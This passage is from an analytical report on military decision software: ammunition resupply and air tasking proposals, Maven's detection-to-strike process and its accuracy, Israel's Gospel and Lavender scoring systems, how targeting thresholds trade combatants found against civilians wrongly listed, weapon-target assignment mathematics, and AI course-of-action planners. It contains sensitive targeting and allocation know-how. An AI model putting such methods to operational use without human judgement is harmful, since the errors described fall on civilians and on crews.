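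The simulation also had a flip point like the one in the truckload example. As the researchers made the planning scenarios more hostile, the placements at first barely changed, because an aircraft moves only when one base overtakes another in the ranking. At the most cautious setting, worst-case readiness rose by 18%, and the average value of the chosen bases fell by 11%. The setting that gave up only 2% of base value delivered about a fifth of that readiness gain, which contradicts Norris and colleagues' claim that most of the protection is available for a much smaller loss of base value.

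Another test used a forecast that gave a 95% chance of no threat anywhere and a 5% chance of a devastating strike on the most valuable base. The average-case method put everything on that base. Its plan scored 64% lower against a simulated enemy that could see this and react than against one that saw nothing. The method that allowed for a reaction moved everything to the second-best base and lost only about 8%. Under two other sets of threats, however, this method scored less than half as much as the average-case method when the enemy could see everything. In one of them, its repeated recalculation kept sending aircraft back towards the base under threat.

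The methods took less than a millisecond to place 200 assets at 30 bases. Norris and colleagues conclude that the slow parts are instead getting good scenarios, processing intelligence and obtaining a commander's approval. Because the threats were invented, the results show how the methods behave but not how many aircraft any of them would save in a war.

### Resupplying the artillery

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose software for two real allocation problems, and neither system existed in July 2026. One is the constantly updated ammunition order in Maven. It has become more urgent because Maven lets the guns find and engage targets faster and so use up their shells sooner. The proposal would change the four steps of resupply planning as follows:

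1. Forecasting the need: Maven already holds the target lists, so this step needs little new data.
2. Reporting stocks and expected use: the Army Software Factory is developing a digital reporting tool called LOG TAK, and the proposal would connect it to Maven so that everyone could see the figures at once.
3. Writing the order: to keep a draft ready, Maven would need the location and condition of depots, stocks and transport units, as it now has for the guns.
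4. Planning the deliveries: Maven would need a live map of which roads are passable and which are under threat. Army engineers are developing tools of this kind. Routing software like that of parcel companies could then draft a delivery plan in minutes.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect the saved time to go to responding faster or comparing more options. They focus on data and routing, but when the depots cannot fill every request, someone will still have to set the equivalent of the ten-to-one ratio.

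*From Reactive to Proactive* (Payne and Tan, 2026) describes Army experiments with parts of this process at the XVIII Airborne Corps, where Payne and Tan worked as logistics planners. Their staff used to ask each unit for its ammunition figures and add them up by hand just before targeting meetings. In 2025 the staff tried taking the figures from the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, the software that manages artillery fire, because it already logs the rounds used in each mission.

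At an exercise in May, the connection to Maven kept failing because the artillery terminal's network address changed, and Palantir's engineers had to keep fixing it. In August, the connection held for the whole five-day exercise. Maven and two competing systems received the data, and one of the competitors, TyrOS from Rune Technologies, used it to generate resupply options.

Payne and Tan acknowledge that the forecasts were weak. Maven's chart assumed that every unit would fire its full allowance every day. A battery with 300 rounds and an allowance of 100 a day would appear to have three days' supply, even if it was firing only 30 a day and had enough for ten. The chart also assumed that every planned delivery would arrive, which overstated future supplies. Crews still manually entered the type and number of rounds at the gun, so staff had to keep checking the totals against the old status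 reports.

The experiment therefore showed that the data could flow, but Payne and Tan report no figures for hours saved or shortages avoided. They next want to add the tables planners use to calculate how many rounds a target needs, so that the forecast comes from the actual target list.

In August 2026 the Marine Corps was testing a "logistics decision engine" for the whole Pacific theatre (Hlad, 2026, *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?*). A month later the Army awarded Palantir $48.1 million to modernise its ammunition management (Terrill, 2026, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*).

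### Planning a day of air operations

The second proposal concerns the air tasking cycle, a much harder problem than resupply. Delivering shells takes a truck, a driver and a road, but an air strike needs a suitable weapon, an aircraft that can carry it, a qualified crew and often escorts, jamming aircraft and tankers for refuelling. The table shows what Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would have software do at each stage.

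| Stage | Hours before flying begins | Proposed role of software |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Outside the proposal |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | Keep one current target list for everyone |
| Choosing weapons and planning missions | Within 48 to 18 | Gather the information, while people decide |
| Allocating aircraft | Within 48 to 18 | Draft the whole plan for people to review |
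| Writing orders | 18 to 12 | Write the documents for people to approve |
| Flying and assessment | From 0 | Outside the proposal |

During target development, staffs at different headquarters keep their own spreadsheets and slides, partly because classification rules and poor connections prevent them from sharing one copy. Over time, the copies come to differ. If one staff receives new information and moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, which records protected places, a planner with yesterday's copy may still send an aircraft to bomb it. A shared, current list would remove this cause of error, but a mistake in it would reach everyone.

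Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would leave weapon choice and detailed mission planning to experienced people, because they doubt that software can do either reliably. The right weapon depends on the purpose of the strike as well as the target. For example, putting a building out of use for a week takes a different weapon from destroying what is inside it. Today, flying units promise a fixed number of flights a day with a general-purpose load, and planners match targets to those flights. If a target needs a special load, planners have to contact the unit to find out whether it can provide one. Software could show planners immediately what each unit has.

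They consider allocation the stage best suited to automation. Planners have to fit all the missions together so that no aircraft, crew or tanker is needed in two places at once. A late change can affect the entire plan. Moving two jets to a new target may use tanker fuel that a third jet needs, delaying a strike that was meant to clear the way for others. People can rarely work through all these effects in the time available, so the target list closes 36 hours before flying starts. One of the two authors saw this repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq and sometimes had to wait three or four days for strikes on a couple of dozen newly urgent targets. Software could recalculate the plan and show the commander which missions a change would disrupt.

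Writing the orders means filling in call signs, radio frequencies, refuelling times and airspace limits for every flight. The existing Air Force system generates the orders from the finished plan. The proposed software would also fill in the details and produce versions that leave out whatever a particular ally is not allowed to see.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect allocation, including human review, to take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. The longer figure comes from a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers. The current Air Force manual describes much the same process and timeline, but nobody seems to have published a newer measurement. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also expect order writing to take only as long as people need to read and approve the documents. The stages they want to speed up take 60 of the cycle's 72 hours, but they do not estimate the length of the new cycle.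 It would depend partly on how quickly people can choose weapons and plan missions, which software would speed up much less.

Their evidence that allocation software would work comes from companies such as FedEx, UPS and Amazon, which assign huge numbers of parcels to vehicles every day and replan when something changes. The comparison works well for constraints, since a tanker's fuel limits a plan much as the space in a van does. It is weaker for the objective. A parcel company can judge a plan by money spent and late deliveries, while air planners have to weigh targets against one another and against the risk to crews. Commanders set the priorities, but software needs them as numbers precise enough to settle every conflict between two missions.

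The Air Force already has tools for parts of the cycle. It is developing a cloud-based suite called KRADOS to replace its planning system from the late 1990s, and some air headquarters use KRADOS with live data. Separate tools help plan airlift, schedule crews and match requests for intelligence to the aircraft that can collect it, but they don't appear to have live connections to those headquarters. None of the tools that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found manages the whole cycle.

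### The missing data

Software can produce a poor allocation if it lacks data on a relevant constraint. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a target that needs four long-range missiles. A squadron has two F-35s that can carry two missiles each, and two pilots are free to fly them. The plan works only if both pilots have a current qualification for that missile, which is recorded in the squadron's own files. Software that treats the pilots as qualified may produce a plan that fails on the day, while treating them as unqualified may leave two suitable aircraft on the ground. So a planner still phones the squadron to check.

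Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call access to data the main obstacle. The US military shares intelligence and the positions of its own units fairly well. It has made much less progress in sharing routine information, such as how much ammunition is in each depot, which trucks have drivers, what spare parts are available and whether each aircraft is ready. Units treat much of this as their own administrative records. Some data owners worry that others will misread the figures or find mistakes in them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider these worries reasonable and would involve the owners in deciding how software uses the data.

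Orders alone have not solved the problem. A Pentagon review called for common data standards about 20 years ago, and further directives followed. In January 2026 the defence secretary told the services to list their data and open it to AI systems. In November, *The Army wants its units to use more data* (Myers, 2026) reported that many Army units are still not set up to do so.

Poor data can also be easier to miss when software writes the plan. In the truckload example, suppose unit A's report is a day old and the unit has since fired two more loads. It now needs six loads on a quiet day, but the plan sends it four. A clerk who adds up the reports by hand might wonder why A's figure hasn't changed since yesterday. The software needs a rule that flags old reports, or its draft will show the out-of-date figure just like the current ones.

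### Placing troops, sensors and air defences

Deciding where to put forces also requires accounting for geography. To place radars, for example, software can use a terrain map to find sites with a wide view, calculate in detail what a radar at each of the best sites would see, and then search for a good combination. The search matters because the best individual sites may not make the best pair. Suppose there are 100 possible approach routes for drones, and a radar at site X can see 60 of them, one at Y can see 55 and one at Z only 35. If X and Y have 50 routes in common, they cover 65 together, whereas X and Z cover 90 if they share only five.

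That calculation treats every route as equally important. A forecast of where drones are likely to come from would let planners give some routes more weight, and Ukraine may soon have such a forecast. InternetUA's *Україна та НАТО створили дві ШІ-моделі для артилерії* (2026) reported that Ukraine's defence ministry announced two models in October 2026, which its armed forces had developed with NATO. One of them, Model 13, uses past attacks, weather and the current situation to forecast how heavily Russia will use drones near the front, which types it will use, and where and when they will probably appear. The developers have tested it on real data, and it is ready to go into the army's systems.

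Model 32 is designed to help plan artillery missions. It takes in the units' tasks, guns, ammunition, firing positions and operational limits. It discards impossible plans, such as those where the shells cannot reach the target or the supplies cannot reach the guns, then ranks the rest. The ministry expects this to shorten planning and reduce the need to compare options by hand, but gave no figure for time saved. The prototype was still in trials in October, as *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia's front-line drone attacks from past data* (Vivdych, 2026) also reported. The ministry presented Models 13 and 32 as separate tools and did not say that Model 13's forecasts would help Model 32 or anyone else choose positions.

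Another NATO model began as a way to study where endangered birds gather and in what numbers. Its creator, Talia Beech, adapted it to estimate the density and direction of Russian military activity, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026). In June 2026 engineers were connecting it to Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, which has more than 200,000 users. The model is meant to help commanders understand what Russian forces are doing, and commanders still decide where to position their own forces.

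The most impressive field result comes from a detection system, Ukraine's Sky Fortress network. Its roughly 14,000 microphones pick up the sound of low-flying drones, and it passes the drones' locations to mobile teams that shoot them down. NATO JALLC's *UAS acoustic sensor systems for artillery and drone threat detection* (2026) mentions reports that Ukrainian forces once intercepted 80 of 84 drones with the help of such sensors. If accurate, this is an excellent result for cheap microphones and quick crews, but one occasion is little evidence of whether software could have chosen better positions for the teams. To test that, Ukraine would have to compare sectors where software suggests the positions with similar sectors where officers choose them unaided, over enough nights for luck to even out.

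## Scoring possible targets and matching weapons to them

When drones approach, an air defence crew has to decide which to shoot at and with what weapon. An attacking force has to make a similar choice about enemy launchers, bunkers and vehicles, but must first identify them in its images. Targeting software scores possible targets and suggests a weapon for each.

### How a detection becomes a strike in Maven

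Suppose an enemy rocket launcher is at the edge of a wood. A satellite photographs it, a drone films it and a receiver picks up its radio. Maven first puts this data on one map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, connected Maven to 179 data sources in 2024, and CSIS reports that the number has since grown. Before Maven, analysts consulted several disconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts between them. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that they spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it.

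Computer-vision models then search the images and give each possible object a label and a confidence score. Maven shows a likely target in a yellow box on the user's screen.

Next, an analyst checks the label, because an object labelled as a launcher could be a lorry carrying pipes. Before treating a correctly labelled launcher as a target, staff also have to establish whose it is, whether they may lawfully attack it and whether it matters more than the other things they could strike. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the XVIII Airborne Corps practised this in its Scarlet Dragon exercises. Soldiers located possible targets, filtered out those that were not lawful and valid, ranked the rest by priority and assigned them to firing units.

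The difference between a detection and a target mattered in practice in 2022, when US staff used Maven to help Ukraine. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson explained that the staff passed on locations under a name that did not quite meet the legal definition of a target. The Ukrainians sometimes acted on a location within seconds.

Once staff have nominated the launcher as a target, Maven ranks the aircraft, guns or ships that could strike it. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven also proposes munitions and a direction of attack. The request then goes up the chain of command on the same platform, and after approval the order goes to the unit.

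Finally, drones or satellites observe the damage, and analysts record it in Maven. According to Klare, Maven can use these reports to produce a new target list within minutes. If an analyst mistakes a burnt-out launcher for a working one, the launcher may go back on the list, and a second crew may risk their lives to bomb it again.

Bateman and Manson discuss how language models speed up the work around a strike but do not find the objects in the images. For instance, a commander can ask for a list of radar stations or missile batteries ranked by strategic importance. Such a ranking is much harder to check than whether an image shows a tank, because an analyst can't see from an image whether a radar station matters more than a command post.

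Army leaders hope the system will eventually let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If the roughly 20 people in the corps' targeting cell split those decisions evenly, with only one person working on each, they would have about 72 seconds per decision.

### How accurately the models recognise objects

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven became public in 2024. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Maven correctly identified tanks about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow. Human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps scored 84%.

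These numbers are now out of date, and earlier ones also varied widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reported an accuracy of about 80% for people, vehicles and buildings a week after the first combat trials began in 2017. But *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book about the project, reports that the models tested in Somalia that year labelled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan the next year, they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

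Much of this variation comes from distribution shift. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan did so 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the models had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. So a single accuracy figure for Maven means little without the object, sensor, place and weather it applies to.

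Engineers can often repair such failures once someone notices them. In early 2022 they collected more satellite images of Ukraine and retrained models overnight on pictures of the Russian columns heading for Kyiv. One model may need 10,000 accurately labelled images. Over 2021 and 2022 the project narrowed more than 1,500 models to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Probasco also describes soldiers who noticed a model getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. They could do this because the two groups worked together in 90-day cycles. A unit without developers nearby might not have been able to fix the problem.

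Changing the sensor can cause similar problems. The Maven team adapted models made for satellite images to run on drones in the Pacific and recognise Chinese warships. The models sometimes recognised a destroyer, but Manson reported that target recognition on the drones had not succeeded. This was partly because the software was late and difficult to fit to many kinds of drone.

A model that is less accurate than an analyst can still find more tanks, because it can examine more images. If a day's images contain 1,000 tanks, spread evenly, and analysts have time to examine a tenth of the images, they would find 84 tanks by spotting 84% of those in the images they examine. A model that spots only 60% but searches every image would find 600. Speed can also protect civilians. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a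 drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second.

Long after its introduction in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten false detections for every square kilometre it examined. At that rate, 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections, and an analyst who dismissed each one in ten seconds would need almost three hours. As with attack warnings, even a good model can produce mostly false alarms when real targets are rare. If the 60% figure is the share of real tanks that the model found, it does not measure false detections.

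The confidence scores can also be wrong. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental model that was right 25% of the time but had a stated confidence of 90%. Simpson, the official who described the test, blamed the training data. The low accuracy would have been less dangerous if the confidence scores had reflected it, because staff could have set aside the doubtful detections for a closer look. Instead, a rule that passed everything above 80% could have let through three wrong detections for every right one.

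No newer official accuracy figure comparable with those of 2024 seems to be public. The Pentagon's AI chief told the conference that Harper covered that US forces struck 13,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, but that number does not show how many detections were correct. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on the system's performance in the war. The models may well have improved a great deal since 2024, but outsiders cannot tell by how much, or whether the accuracy gap between good weather and snow has closed.

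### What Gospel and Lavender score

Israel has used two systems in Gaza to score possible targets. Gospel evaluates buildings, tunnels and other infrastructure, while Lavender ranks people by how likely they are to be a threat (*Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Public knowledge of both comes mainly from official statements and from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalists. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cautions that it is often hard to tell exactly which technologies such systems contain.

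Gospel searches surveillance data for signs of military use and recommends targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that the targeting directorate using it produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, compared with about 50 per year previously. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found a gap in the training data from that period because analysts had kept intelligence on confirmed targets but discarded intelligence on places they had examined and rejected.

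A model needs examples of both confirmed and rejected targets. Suppose every confirmed command post in the data has guards, antennas and visitors at night. A hospital may have all three, and a model trained without any rejected hospitals cannot learn what distinguishes them from command posts. The institute's vice-president hoped that Israel had since corrected this omission.

Lavender became public in April 2024, when six Israeli intelligence officers described it to +972 Magazine and Local Call, which shared the accounts with The Guardian. They said it had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to the officers, the army approved wide use of the list after checking a sample and finding it 90% accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and added nothing except a stamp of approval.

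The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. Israel has also compared the system to an elaborate Excel sheet. The dispute over whether analysts made those independent checks matters more than the label, because a spreadsheet can rank people too. The military's account of the rule and the officers' accounts of what happened could both be true if staff did not follow the rule, and neither side has released records that would settle the matter.

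If the 90% figure applied to all 37,000 men, about 3,700 would have been listed by mistake. But the published accounts do not explain how the army chose the sample or determined whether each man was a militant. If the checkers relied on the same intelligence as the software, they could have repeated its mistakes. The figure also leaves out the militants Lavender missed, and it applies only to the cut-off and the definition of a militant in use when the army drew the sample.

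### What happens when the threshold moves

To turn scores into a list of possible targets, someone chooses a threshold, the lowest score that puts a person on the list. In a hypothetical population of 100,000 men, 5,000 are combatants and 95,000 are civilians, and software scores each man from 0 to 100.

| Lowest score listed | People listed | Combatants listed | Combatants missed | Civilians wrongly listed | Share of list that is wrong |
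|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2,050 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 50 | 2% |
| 80 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 1,400 | 400 | 10% |
| 70 | 6,400 | 4,400 | 600 | 2,000 | 31% |
| 60 | 11,700 | 4,700 | 300 | 7,000 | 60% |

The software is the same in every row. Lowering the threshold finds more combatants but wrongly flags civilians at an increasing rate, because the few combatants not yet found have scores similar to those of many civilians.

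Suppose the staff test a sample at a threshold of 80 and find that 10% of the list is wrong. Later, under pressure for more targets, a commander lowers the threshold to 70, which adds 2,400 people, of whom 1,600 are civilians. The error rate is now 31% for the whole list and about 67% for the added names, but officers may go on quoting 10%.

Choosing a threshold also implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is relative to the other, though few commanders would state it as a ratio. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 catches 800 more combatants but wrongly lists 1,600 more civilians. On these numbers alone, that makes sense only to someone who considers wrongly listing a civilian no more than half as bad as missing a combatant. Lowering it from 90 to 80 catches 1,600 more combatants and wrongly lists 350 more civilians, which could be acceptable to someone who considers the civilian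 error up to about four and a half times as bad.

The harm from wrongly listing someone depends on how the list is used. If analysts use it only to choose whom to investigate, a threshold of 70 may be reasonable, because careful investigation can clear most of the 2,000 civilians. If officers approve strikes after a 20-second review, the same threshold could lead to those civilians' deaths.

The definition of a combatant, like the threshold, affects the measured error. Suppose that 600 of the 2,000 civilians listed at a threshold of 70 are police officers and civil defence workers. If the staff count them as combatants, the measured error falls from 31% to 22%, although the same people are on the list. The officers who spoke to +972 said that the number of men on Lavender's list changed with where the army set the threshold, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police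 and civil defence workers. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) treats loose definitions of a military target as part of Lavender's danger, along with the 10% error and the links between military systems.

Commanders also set a third limit, on how many bystanders a strike may kill. The officers said that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant at some stages of the war, as few as five at another, and more than 100 for a top commander. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The newspaper found that the limit had rarely reached ten in earlier wars with Hamas. In response to the +972 accounts, the Israeli military said that it weighs the expected harm separately for each target and does not strike when the harm would be excessive.

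The limit commanders set on bystander deaths per strike can matter more than the accuracy of the scores. If an army struck everyone on a list of 4,000 people that wrongly included 400 civilians, and each strike killed one bystander on average, 4,000 bystanders would die, ten times the number of people wrongly listed. A list without errors would spare those 400, but most of the bystanders would still die. The accounts from Gaza therefore suggest that the limits commanders accepted contributed at least as much to civilian deaths as the software's mistakes did.

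Commanders may reasonably use different thresholds in different places. Manson reported an argument that forces fighting at sea could tolerate less precise recognition than forces in a city. If civilian ships have had time to leave an area, almost everything still there belongs to the enemy, and a model that detects ships without identifying them may be good enough. The argument depends on the civilians having left, and the attacker's own ships still need protection from the same models.

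### Choosing a weapon for one target

Once a target is approved, the software can discard any option that cannot work, such as a jet without enough fuel to get home. Ranking the rest requires deciding what counts as better. Suppose the rocket launcher at the edge of the wood could drive off at any moment and a farmhouse stands nearby. The figures below are made up.

| Option | Minutes to strike | Chance the launcher is still there | Chance of destroying it if so | Overall chance | Danger to the farmhouse |
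|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery | 4 | 90% | 50% | 45% | Medium |
| Jet with a large bomb | 10 | 75% | 90% | 68% | High |
| Drone with a small missile | 15 | 60% | 75% | 45% | Low |

Artillery ranks first for speed, the jet for chance of success, and the drone for the safety of the people in the farmhouse. A display that showed only time, distance and fuel would omit the data needed for the last two rankings. Staff can calculate the danger to the people there separately, but they have to do it before the top-ranked option starts to look like the obvious choice.

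The chances in the table are also predictions. Estimating what a weapon will do to a target, which planners call weaponeering, requires knowing how the target is built and how precisely the weapon hits. If the software has misidentified the launcher, the estimate describes the weapon's effect on the wrong kind of object.

Ukraine has used a matching system called GIS Arta for years. Observers and drone crews enter a target's location, and the software helps commanders pass it to a suitable gun, mortar or launcher within range. Press accounts in 2022 compared it to Uber, because it finds a nearby gun as the app finds a nearby driver, and reported that it had cut the time between finding a target and firing from about 20 minutes to one or two. The speed comes largely from sharing locations quickly, and a simple matching rule may be enough for much of the rest. The system also lets guns spread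 over a wide area fire at the same target, which makes them harder for the enemy to find than a battery in one place.

Choosing the best weapon for each target in turn can give a poor result overall. Suppose one jet can reach target A in 10 minutes and target B in 12, while a second needs 15 minutes for A and 60 for B. If the commander accepts the top-ranked option for A, the first jet goes there and B has to wait an hour for the second. Sending the first jet to B and the second to A would complete both strikes within 15 minutes. CSIS describes Maven's algorithm as ranking assets for a given strike. Israel's Fire Factory comes closer to planning all the strikes together. Bloomberg reported before the Gaza war that it calculates munition loads, assigns targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule.

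### Sharing weapons among several targets

Mathematicians have worked on this since the 1950s under the name of the weapon-target assignment problem. The textbook version distributes a limited number of weapons so that the total value of the targets left standing is as low as possible on average:

Minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ nⱼ for each weapon type *j*

Vᵢ is the value of target *i*, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that one weapon of type *j* destroys it. The software chooses xᵢⱼ, the number of weapons of type *j* to fire at target *i*, and can't use more than the nⱼ in stock. The product is the chance that the target survives every weapon fired at it. If a weapon destroys its target 70% of the time, the target's chance of surviving is 0.3 for one weapon and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for two.

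The same formula works for defence, where the targets are incoming drones and each drone's value is the value of the site it will destroy if nobody stops it. For example, a crew might have three interceptors, each 70% effective, to use against two drones, one heading for a site worth 10 and the other for a site worth 6.

| Interceptors at first / second drone | Expected loss at the site worth 10 | Expected loss at the site worth 6 | Total |
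|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 0 | 0.27 | 6 | 6.27 |
| 2 / 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 1 / 2 | 3 | 0.54 | 3.54 |
| 0 / 3 | 10 | 0.16 | 10.16 |

The best plan is to fire two interceptors at the drone threatening the more valuable site, which is worth 10, and one at the other drone, because each further interceptor fired at the same drone achieves less. Against the drone threatening the more valuable site, the first interceptor prevents an expected loss of 7, the second 2.1 and the third only 0.63. A first interceptor at the other drone prevents 4.2, so the crew should fire it before firing a second at either drone. Even with this plan, the more valuable site has a 9% chance of being hit, and there is only a 64% chance that both sites escape.

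The best allocation can change if someone values the sites differently, even when the drones and interceptors stay the same. Suppose the second site is a power station, and the government raises its value from 6 to 12 as winter approaches. Sending two interceptors at the first drone and one at the second now gives an expected loss of 4.5, while the reverse gives 4.08. The third interceptor should go to the second drone once the second site is worth more than 10. Because the crew may have only seconds to act, someone has to choose these values beforehand, and people near the lower-valued site will bear the consequences.

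When interceptors are identical, assigning each one in turn to the drone where it prevents the most expected loss produces the best plan. Different weapons make the problem far harder. If each of 20 different weapons can go to any of 20 targets, there are about 10²⁶ possible plans. Stuart Lloyd and Hans Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method can solve every large case quickly. Software can instead use approximate methods that find good plans fast. The remaining error often matters much less than the uncertainty in the values and probabilities people enter.

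One of those uncertainties is whether interceptors fail independently. The formula assumes that a second interceptor still has a 70% chance of hitting after the first one misses. If the first missed because of jamming, the second will probably miss too. In the extreme case where all interceptors fired at a drone hit or miss together, the second adds nothing. The expected loss is then 4.8 under either of the two sensible plans, instead of the 2.7 that the software calculated.

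In the textbook version, the crew also has to fire all three interceptors at once. If they have time, they can fire one at each drone and save the third for a drone that survives. If both survive, they fire it at the one threatening the more valuable site. This reduces the expected loss from 2.7 to about 1.8, and nearly half the time they keep the third interceptor for the next attack. The drones must still be far enough away for another shot, and the crew needs a sensor that can quickly tell a hit from a miss.

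Mistakes in identifying objects also affect the choice of weapons. Suppose the software estimates a 50% chance that the first drone is a harmless decoy. Its expected damage falls from 10 to 5, below the second drone's 6, so the best plan now sends two interceptors at the second and one at the first. If the estimate is sound, that is the right choice. If the drone was plainly real and the 50% came from a badly calibrated model, the expected loss is 3.54 instead of the 2.7 the crew could have achieved, even though the assignment software calculated correctly.

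## Software that proposes courses of action

A course of action sets out not only which weapons to use against which targets, but also which units move, by what route and in what order, and what they do if the enemy reacts. CADET produced such plans with hand-written rules, and Deep Green was meant to do so by simulating possible futures. Newer software searches through simulated battles, learns from practice or uses a language model. Any of these methods can produce a plan that reads well but cannot be carried out.

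In an invented example, a brigade has to get ten companies, some with 65-tonne tanks, across a river with four bridges. The northern bridge is too weak for the tanks.

### Searching through simulated battles

A search program needs a map, a list of units, rules for movement and combat, assumptions about the enemy and a formula for scoring the result. It generates plans, runs each one through a simulator and keeps those that score best. If each of ten companies can use any of four bridges at any of three starting times, there are 12¹⁰ possible plans, or about 62 billion. Testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about two years. The program therefore tests a sample, makes small changes to the better plans and drops weak ones early. Some programs also look for the enemy's best reply to each move, as chess software does.

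If the simulator has no weight limits for bridges, the program may send the tanks over the northern bridge because that route is shortest. The staff then receive a precise timetable for crossing a bridge that can't carry the tanks. A longer search can make such errors more likely, because plans that benefit from a mistake in the simulator get higher scores.

Luck can also make a plan look better than it is. Suppose the program tests 1,000 plans in 20 simulated battles each, and every plan has a 50% chance of success. The best-looking plan will typically have won about 17 of its 20 battles, so the display may show an 85% chance of success. Running that plan through a few hundred new battles would bring the figure down to about 50%. The new battles would not reveal the weak bridge, because they would use the same faulty map.

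### Learning from practice

Reinforcement learning also needs a simulator and a scoring formula. The program plays a scenario repeatedly and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned the most points. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an earlier program of this kind that needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn a single river-crossing scenario. A trained program can respond quickly, but it usually needs more training if the terrain or the forces change. For example, if every bridge in training could carry tanks, the program won't have learned to avoid weak ones.

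The scoring formula can favour a plan that a commander would not, even when the simulator is accurate. In that river-crossing scenario, a side gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each of its own units destroyed and 10 for each retreat across a bridge. A company that crosses, destroys one enemy unit and is then wiped out therefore earns 10 points, while a company that stays safely on its own side earns none. A commander who needs that company the next day might still prefer to keep it back.

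### Asking a language model

A language model can draft a plan without practising the scenario. Goecks and Waytowich, of the US Army's research laboratory, built COA-GPT on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023. They gave it four kinds of information:

- the mission, which was to cross the river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective
- the names and coordinates of four bridges
- the type and position of every unit on both sides
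- a few sentences of Army doctrine on ways to attack and defend

The model returned a named plan with a short explanation and one order for each friendly unit. A person could ask for changes in ordinary language. Once the person approved the plan, the software ran it in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II.

Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. Working from text alone, COA-GPT scored higher on average than the reinforcement learning programs. After human feedback, the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score. However, COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other programs did, and the expert lost the fewest. COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start, while the expert and the other programs could react throughout the battle.

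This was an easy test of planning because the enemy units held fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol. The feedback also supplied a large part of the tactics, since it specified which unit should take one of the bridges and that most of the others should split up and attack the enemy's two artillery units. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 Turbo, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

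The design still shows how a language model can produce a convincing plan that doesn't work. The model was instructed to explain why each plan was feasible, so every plan came with an argument for its feasibility before anyone had simulated it. Even in the sample plan included in the instructions, the order for an aircraft unit had an infantry unit's identification number, and another order used a command that was not on the permitted list. Both errors are easy to miss because the format looks right.

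In the invented river crossing, a model might write that the tanks will cross the northern bridge at 04:00 under artillery cover, even though the bridge can't carry their weight. A good current model would probably avoid this mistake if the bridge's weight limit were in its documents. If the limit is only in an engineer's notebook, the model may leave it out or assume a figure, and the plan will read just as smoothly. A separate program can check weights, distances, fuel and timings, but without the limit it can't check whether the bridge will hold the tanks.

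### People and software in the Air Force's trials

The US Air Force has compared software with human staffs in a series of trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams, mostly from companies, build tools for one step of battle management, and military crews work on the same problems with and without the tools. The first three trials took place in 2025.

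| Trial | Task | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | An early battle-management step | Baseline | About seven times as fast, with no more mistakes |
| DASH-2 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3 | Propose whole courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% workable | Under a minute, 97% workable for the best tool |

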